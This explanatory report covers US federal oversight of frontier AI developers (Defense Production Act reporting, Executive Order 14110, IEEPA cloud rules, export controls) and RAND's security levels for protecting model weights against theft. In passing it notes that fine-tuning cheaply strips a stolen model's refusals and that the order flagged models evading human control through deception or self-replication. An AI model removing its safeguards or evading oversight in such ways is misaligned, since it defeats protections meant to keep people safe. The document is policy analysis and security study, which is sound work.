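# US federal oversight of private AI development and the protection of model weights from foreign adversaries

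## Model weights, frontier models and the laws involved

Federal oversight of frontier AI in the United States is a patchwork of reporting duties, testing arrangements and export controls, most of which date from 2023 or later. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Starting with an executive order in October 2023, federal officials have claimed powers to make these companies report on their work, to test models before release, and to control who abroad may have them. The statutes they rely on date from 1950, 1977 and 2018, before any company sold a model of this kind. Much of the dispute is about how broadly their wording can be read, and a good deal of it also concerns the files known as model weights.

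### What weights are

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, is a fairly short piece of code. A capable model and a useless one can have the same architecture and differ only in their weights.

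A model's weights are set by training, not written by hand. Developers start with random values, so the model's first predictions are noise. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model predict each next token, and measures how much probability it gave to the token that followed. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of small change in each weight would have made the prediction less wrong. It moves all the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model on narrower material, consisting of sample conversations, problems with checkable answers, and grades on its own replies. In this stage the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Its refusals, such as declining to help with a nerve agent, are stored in the same weights as the rest of its behavior.

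Lawmakers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Although the weights are expensive to produce, they cost almost nothing to copy. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

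### Holding the weights and using the model over the internet

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They type into a website or connect their own software to the developer's, which sends their text to a data centre where the developer runs the model and returns the answer. The developer therefore keeps control of every use, and can cap the number of requests, keep logs, run separate filter programs over questions and answers, close an account, or withdraw the model.

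Someone with a copy of the weights faces none of this. A single server with eight recent high-end AI chips has enough memory for the 400-billion-weight model above, and its owner can run the model day and night without anyone else seeing the questions. The copy doesn't include the developer's filters, which run on the developer's machines. It does include the model's tendency to refuse some requests, but a little further training on examples in which the model complies weakens or removes that tendency for a tiny fraction of the original cost. The holder can also read the model's intermediate numbers as it works and search for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Some of those inputs will also work against the version that the developer still offers to the public. No one can recall a copy, and because theft leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice for some time.

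Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the training data or the know-how for building the next model, and the stolen copy becomes outdated quickly when developers release new models every few months. Capability can also spread without theft. A rival with ordinary internet access can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

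### Two aims

Governments commissioned many of the most dangerous technologies of the twentieth century, above all nuclear weapons, so officials knew what existed. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, decide for themselves what to build and are the first to know what their models can do. They may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. If that model can break into computer networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials with no insight into the developer's work may find out only on release day, at the same time as foreign intelligence services.

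The federal government had not examined the AI industry very closely before 2023. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI.

A rival state that obtains a model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run without paying for it and without the advanced chips that US export controls are meant to keep from it. Its hackers or weapons scientists can then use the model.

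Government oversight of AI models and protection of their weights are separate aims. A company could tell the government everything about its models but guard the weights badly, or guard them very well and tell officials nothing. A developer that publishes its weights lets the US government, China and Russia all examine the finished model in full. The two aims can also conflict, because every copy given to a government tester is another that must be protected.

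One legal tool can serve both oversight of AI development and protection of model weights. The 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to demand information from developers of "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general models that could pose serious security risks. According to Bullock and colleagues, developers had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and officials can learn from these results what the lab has built. Developers also had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how the company protected them. Both demands relied on the same power in the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War.

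### What an executive order can do

The order needed that statute. An executive order is a directive from the president that can tell a department to open a testing office or draft a rule, but it creates no new power over a private company. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress, explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Congress can delegate that power beforehand or ratify the order afterwards.

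The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* quotes Justice Hugo Black's rule that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Since a wartime president could not seize steel mills on his own authority, a claim that Article II alone lets a president command an AI lab would be hard to defend.

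When the Court ruled, the two-year-old Defense Production Act (DPA) included a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers thought the procedure too slow for the crisis and did not rely on it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the requisition title lapse in 1953, along with titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit. Today's DPA therefore has no requisition title under which the government could take a company's weights.

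### The legal tools

An order can bind an AI developer only if a statute authorizes it. Otherwise, compliance depends on the developer's consent.

| Legal tool | What the government can do with it | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I (priorities and allocations) | Make a company accept a federal order and fill it ahead of other customers; allocate materials, services and facilities | The president's judgement that this is necessary or appropriate for national defense |
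| DPA Title III (funding) | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | A determination that the product or capacity is essential to national defense, and money from Congress |
| DPA Title VII (general provisions) | Demand information from companies, under section 705; approve agreements among competitors | For information, the president's judgement that it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act |
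| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Investigate, block, regulate or prohibit imports, exports and other dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from wholly or largely outside the country |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons | An item, destination, user or use that the rules control; no emergency |
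| Voluntary agreements with developers | Whatever the company accepts, such as testing before release | The company's consent |

Title I has the most direct force. Its text, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require any person "capable of their performance" to accept defense orders and put them first. To control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires this finding only for that kind of control, although CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a general condition. An order that one AI company serve the Pentagon before its other customers would not obviously require the finding.

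The CRS report covers a pending bill that would limit Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026.

Title III works through incentives, and presidents of both parties have used it freely. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Title III's uses are so varied partly because Congress has several times widened the statutory definition of "national defense", which, according to Bullock and colleagues, now includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, among other things. Grabow objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian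 Cato Institute, that a tool for wartime mobilisation has become a general means for presidents to intervene in the economy. The broad definition of "national defense" helps the government in the case of AI, because it is hard to argue that a model able to attack power grids has nothing to do with it.

The DPA's weakness is that it expires. It lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it, and CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the next end date. A stopgap spending law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to December 11, 2026. Without another renewal, most of the act would expire, including the power to demand information. The provision on agreements among competitors is one of the few that would survive. It shields companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate on defense needs with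 the government's approval, which could matter if rival labs wanted to share security methods.

IEEPA appears to grant broad powers, but only against threats that come substantially from abroad. It therefore fits the theft of weights by a foreign state much better than the release of a dangerous model by an American company to Americans. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in February 2026, ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the Court reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, and that the verbs around "regulate" concern sanctions on foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An AI developer with overseas customers fits that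 last description, so the ruling leaves room for controls on whom it may serve abroad.

The justices did not settle whether the major questions doctrine applied, and that question may matter more for AI. Under the doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to take steps of extraordinary economic and political significance, and courts are especially wary when an agency claims a large new power under an old statute. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues applied the doctrine to the tariffs. Three others in the majority thought ordinary reading of the text was enough, and the three dissenters thought IEEPA clear enough to satisfy the doctrine. A licensing system for AI models based on the DPA of 1950 or IEEPA of 1977 invites the same objection. Bullock and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in 2024. They ranked the DPA, the EAR and IEEPA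 among the most promising existing powers, but their short answer to whether such powers could support a comprehensive system of tracking and licensing was "no".

Export controls have a firmer legal basis. For nearly a quarter-century, the government kept the EAR in force under IEEPA, according to CRS's *Export Controls*. In August 2018, the Export Control Reform Act replaced that arrangement with what the law firm Akin Gump called permanent statutory authority in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). The Act also requires the executive branch to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security. Exporting them to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, must at least require a licence.

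Under US export control rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export (a "deemed export"). BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS cannot use the rules to stop a company from training a model or to make it report on a model that is never exported. The rules are suited to keeping weights from foreign rivals, but they give officials information about labs only through what companies must disclose when they apply for a licence.

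Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can give government testers early access to a model that no export rule covers, and the government can accept without an emergency or a finding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under such agreements. But a company can decline or stop, and how free it feels to do so depends partly on what the government could do to it under the statutes above.

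## The 2023 order and the duty to report under the Defense Production Act

The federal government sought voluntary commitments from AI developers before it imposed requirements on them. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight such commitments. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the text. Among other things, the companies agreed to red-team major new models for risks involving weapons, hacking and self-replication, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations.

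Under the third commitment, each company would treat the unreleased weights of its most powerful models as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador had both already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had also briefed the labs on cybersecurity.

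The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not cover a new model that merely matched them. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the basis of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The clause also left companies free to publish their weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days before the announcement.

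Nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do so from outside. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories (Apple had joined in 2024) on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 52 percent. On weight security, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only three questions dealt with weights, so 17 percent amounts to eight passes out of 48.

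That score measures disclosure, and a company can guard its weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. Some signatories barely develop models. Even so, nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider could not tell whether most of them had kept their promise to protect model weights.

The companies meant their commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was in preparation.

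### Who had to report, and what

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2(a) also affected private companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models.

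A developer had to describe any training under way or planned, including the physical and digital protections against tampering by sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and possessed the weights, and how it protected them. It also had to report red-team results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any red-team tests they had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

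The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. This covered cloud companies that rent out chips but don't build frontier models themselves.

Section 4.2(a) mainly required companies to report information to the government. It did not require them to fix weaknesses or delay releases, so a company with weak protection for its model weights could comply by describing that protection. Until the testing guidance existed, a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

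The order defined a dual-use foundation model by five criteria. The model had to be trained on broad data and generally use self-supervision, in which the data supply the right answers, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. It had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

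The order listed three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model that refused these tasks still met the definition. That was sensible, since anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

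### Where the thresholds fell

The last part of the definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until someone has trained and tested it. Commerce needed a trigger it could apply beforehand, so the order set interim thresholds in arithmetic operations and told the department to replace or update them regularly. In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs export controls, proposed its own thresholds in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

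| Trigger | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

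A developer can estimate the total for a planned model from the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that each weight performs when the model processes a token, and about four go into working out how to adjust that weight afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

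This is 4 percent below the reporting threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. With 42 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have had to report its training plans, security arrangements and test results to the government.

The drafters meant the threshold to cover models that did not yet exist. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients from the weeks after the signing, cites a *Time* report in which an official said the threshold would miss current models but probably cover the next generation. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 1/318 of the threshold.

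The cluster threshold covered facilities that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same run would take 29 days.

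The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depended on how their speed was measured. Morrison Foerster cites a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, which would put the threshold at about 50,000 chips. But that speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications. BIS proposed to measure speed without sparsity, which halves the H100's speed at the same numerical precision and raises the threshold to about 101,000 chips. An operator with exactly 100,000 H100s would have been 1 percent below it.

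The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because a specialised model can be small and still matter for weapons. But it fitted poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires "tens of billions" of parameters. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens of genetic sequence, takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations and exceeds the threshold, yet is far too small to meet the definition. Morrison Foerster read the order as automatically treating any model above a threshold as a dual-use model, which solves the problem in practice, although the mismatch remains in the order's text.

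### The argument from section 705

The order cited the DPA as its authority without naming a section. Bullock and colleagues inferred that it relied on section 705 because its phrase "information, reports, or records" echoes that section. BIS confirmed this in its 2024 proposal.

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The president may also inspect premises and property, take sworn testimony, and require people to keep records. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but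 the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Congress set two conditions on inquiries under this section. A competent authority must define an inquiry's scope and purpose before it starts, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet in 2023 because no agency had good data on frontier models. The section also lets the president conduct inquiries for two years after the act lapses, which is hard to reconcile with the act's separate termination clause.

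BIS argued in the Federal Register that the military's suppliers already used AI models. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used them to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise, and security firms used them to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all these products further, and other countries were working to build such models into their own defenses. BIS reasoned that American suppliers would need these models to keep up, so the government had to be ready to ensure that American models were available. To do that, it had to know how many companies were developing them or had the hardware to do so, and what kinds of models were coming.

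The bureau then turned to the quality of the models. A weapon built around an unreliable model could kill people by accident, so the government needed to know how developers trained and tested their models. It also needed to know about the models' security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model on which the military relied. Finally, foreign states or terrorists might use such models to make weapons, so officials needed to know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether to pay for countermeasures, or to judge whether the safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

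A careful buyer would want to know most of this about a supplier, and it fits easily within an act about the industrial base. The final step treats the model as a threat to watch, whether or not the military ever buys it. That step probably mattered most to the order's drafters, since a procurement office has little reason to ask if a product can copy itself. But the government could lose the argument on that step and still keep most of its questions, because a buyer needs to know whether someone could steal or tamper with the model it depends on.

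### The surveys of 2024 and the rule that followed

BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Six months later, according to Bullock and colleagues, the department still had not published any details of what it was asking companies.

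In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey a recurring requirement. Any American citizen, permanent resident or company above a threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would notify the bureau by email each quarter. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a confusing one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau.

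BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The estimate included zero even though the bureau had had nearly eight months to study the answers to a compulsory survey. Either it did not know whether any company had exceeded the thresholds, or it preferred not to say so in public.

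The questions would have covered training plans, weights, red-team results, and other information on safety and reliability or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This fourth category would have let officials ask about almost anything. BIS listed it among the subjects that section 4.2(a) mandated, but the section does not include it.

BIS's proposal also did not explain whether a company should add successive training runs together. The order's threshold counted all the computing power used to train a model, while BIS's applied to any "training run" above 10²⁶ operations. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model above could have used 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations for its main run and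 another 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, then argued that neither run crossed the threshold.

The proposal also did not provide for inspections, although section 705 permits them. Officials would have had to trust a company's description of its security or ask it further questions.

Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not finalized, based on a copy from that November. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out. The duty to report never got beyond the survey stage. But Section 705 did not change, so another administration could send a similar survey without waiting for Congress, provided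 the DPA is in force.

### Was the duty lawful, and was it sensible?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned the order's legality from the start. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit against it as of July 2024, and its repeal six months later left the question unsettled. The arguments still matter because the Defense Production Act remains the most obvious basis for any future demand for information.

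For decades BIS had used section 705 mainly for one-time surveys of particular industries, such as a 2022 assessment of the supply chains behind information and communications technology. Bullock and colleagues call an indefinite duty to report unusual, though they otherwise think the order's legal basis is fairly good. They also note that when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to the peacetime collection of industrial data under section 705. He thought it would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

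The government's best reply is that the statute's phrase "reports and the keeping of such records" suits a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire, and that the statute doesn't limit how often the president may ask. The 2003 sentence on industry studies also counts against Bush's view, since Congress added it eleven years after he spoke. A critic could answer that Congress endorsed studies and that a quarterly filing with no end date is not a study, but the sentence uses "includes", which normally introduces an example and leaves the general power intact. The critics have a stronger argument in the requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance. A fixed list of questions about training, weights and tests meets that requirement, but a catch-all for anything of concern to national security probably doesn't.

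Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that the DPA exists to secure supplies of tangible goods in a crisis. She cites its use for defense contracts and minerals in the 1950s, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline under Ford, synthetic fuels under Carter, and ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic. She considers some recent uses unlawful, such as Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's measures against a baby formula shortage, because neither shortage threatened the country's defense. In her view, the AI order had the same defect because it dealt partly with speculative future dangers and partly with present problems, such as job losses, that have no direct connection to national security.

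Mehra's account of past practice is useful, but her evidence about the order comes largely from the wrong part of it. She quotes passages on discrimination, fraud, displaced workers and the labelling of AI content from its opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2(a), the part that relied on the DPA, covered security, biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. Those subjects fit the DPA's broad definition of national defense, and Mehra accepts that the critical infrastructure the Act protects may be "physical or cyber-based".

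Some opponents argue that the act is about production, so the president cannot use it for restriction. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as moulding its parts. They point to a 2018 survey under section 705 of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft, which included more than ten pages on companies' physical security and cybersecurity spending. The survey is a close precedent for asking how a company protects its weights, but less close when the military has not bought the model and may never buy it. The opponents' objection also misdescribes the order, which restricted nothing. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, so the government did not have to declare one first, contrary to what some critics assumed.

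**The major questions doctrine.** Critics could also argue that the duty to report was significant enough to need clear authorisation from Congress. AI was important, the statute was 73 years old, and nobody had used it to oversee the development of a new technology in this way. But the duty itself was modest. At most 15 companies would have spent a combined 5,000 hours on paperwork, and none needed permission to train or sell anything. Congress had also explicitly authorised the executive to demand information. A court would have had to hold that a modest use of an express power becomes a major question because the industry is important, and that reasoning would put most surveys of important industries at risk.

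The doctrine would have more force if officials had used the reports to delay releases. If BIS had told a company that it would keep asking questions until the company postponed a model, the duty to report would have worked as a licensing requirement, which nothing in the text of section 705 authorises. The doctrine is therefore a better argument against what the reporting system might have become than against the system that BIS proposed.

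A frontier developer's plans for the next six months are among its most valuable information. Section 705 forbids officials to disclose information that a company submits in confidence, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. Willful violations are a crime. Companies also have some constitutional protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe the owner compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential.

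These rules restrain officials but don't protect the information from spies. A file on where every leading lab keeps its weights and how it defends them would help anyone planning to steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, while proposing that companies report their planned training runs by email. Chinese hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account in 2023. The risk of a leak from the government is probably the most serious objection to the system, because a leak could defeat one of the system's purposes.

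The free speech objection is weaker. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and some companies have used it to fight disclosure laws. Courts are most suspicious when a law makes a business publish opinions or take a side in a public controversy. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report facts (who holds the weights, what the tests found) to an agency in confidence, much as tax and banking laws do. It would have been easier to attack if it had required companies to give their own views of how dangerous their models might be to society.

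**Computing power as a measure of danger.** Morrison Foerster predicted that some companies would design models to fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in US export rules. The measure is crude even without such evasion. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, depending on their data and methods. Better methods also let later developers match an older model with less computing. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by running it longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

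The case for the threshold is mostly about timing. A company can easily calculate how much computing it plans to use before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model, which may be stolen before it is tested. A threshold also keeps small developers out of the reporting system entirely. However, missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse than requiring paperwork for a harmless one above it. That argues for a low threshold, but the order set one above virtually every model then in use. The order relied on Commerce to revise the threshold regularly, and eleven months later BIS proposed the same figure, 10²⁶.

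### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2 also contained a second reporting scheme, based on different law. Export controls could stop a Chinese company from buying advanced chips, but it might still rent them from an American cloud provider. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) required Commerce to propose rules that would alert the government to such rentals.

An American provider would have to report any foreign person who used its service to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, including at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. It could let foreign companies resell its cloud services only if they filed the same reports through it. Resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Banks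 follow similar rules, known as "know your customer" requirements.

For the cloud rules, President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a declared emergency and a foreign interest in the transaction. He extended an existing emergency, which President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity and President Trump had extended to cloud services on January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office. The cloud providers' foreign customers satisfied the foreign-interest requirement. In one respect, this gave the cloud rules a stronger legal basis than the domestic reporting duty, since IEEPA is meant for regulating dealings with foreigners. Their weak point was the link between a 2015 emergency about hacking and a customer who might be training a model for an unrelated purpose.

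The interim test was also easier to avoid than the domestic one. A foreign customer's model met it only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A customer who rented half that capacity could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, at 40 percent of theoretical speed, and no one would have had to report it. The reports also covered only training, so they would not have included a thief who ran a stolen model on an American cloud. Identity checks might have caught a thief who gave a real name.

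In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, a duty that went back to Trump's 2021 order. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump repealed Biden's order a year later. The repeal removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left in place the 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks.

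## How model weights could be stolen and what protection requires

The 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government how they protected their weights, but officials had no agreed scale for judging the answers. Seven months later, RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government on defense, proposed a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study lists ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5.

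RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (they give the number as 31 in their conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and six were national security officials. The researchers listed possible attack routes and looked for a real case of each. They kept a route if they found a case, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely. Thirty-eight routes, in nine categories, met at least one of these criteria.

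| Family | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to make a company's machines obey outside commands |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks staff out of passwords, guesses them or finds them exposed |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Attacks the system that decides who may log in |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
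| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or imitates a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, taps lines or reads signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines, by means ranging from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Works through a supplier of equipment, software or services |
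| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or plants an employee, or obtains approved access |

Conventional hacking, in the first four rows, accounts for only 15 of the 38. RAND's main conclusion from the list is that strong defenses against one family of attacks don't make up for weak defenses against another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an attacker finds a forgotten backup or bribes an engineer who is in debt.

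The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an ordinary technology company. The scores are rough averages of opinion, since most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about conventional hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed about spying on equipment's stray signals, large stocks of secret software flaws, and what the best-equipped states can do. The scores are therefore least reliable for those states, which are the attackers that matter most to Washington.

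RAND scored eight attack routes as feasible for states but out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker. A company that plans only against criminals has no reason to defend against them. RAND thought its scores were more likely too low than too high, because many of its national security interviewees said that most top-level state operations they knew of had never come to light. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is plausible because spies try to keep their operations secret.

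### Five attackers and five levels

RAND defined each security level by the class of attacker it should stop, and measured the attackers in people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
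| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, encryption of weights in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
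| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, suppliers of extreme reliability, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good corporate practice, thoroughly applied. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already be inside, such as a disgruntled employee or a hacker using an employee's laptop. Researchers at an SL3 company can still run experiments on a model, but only through software that doesn't give them access to the weights file.

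At SL4, the company can no longer trust software at the critical points, because leading states hold many "zero-days", flaws the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. RAND therefore wanted the most important rules built into hardware. It also wanted confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, so that someone who controls the rest of the server still can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly considered confidential computing the best next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for commercial use.

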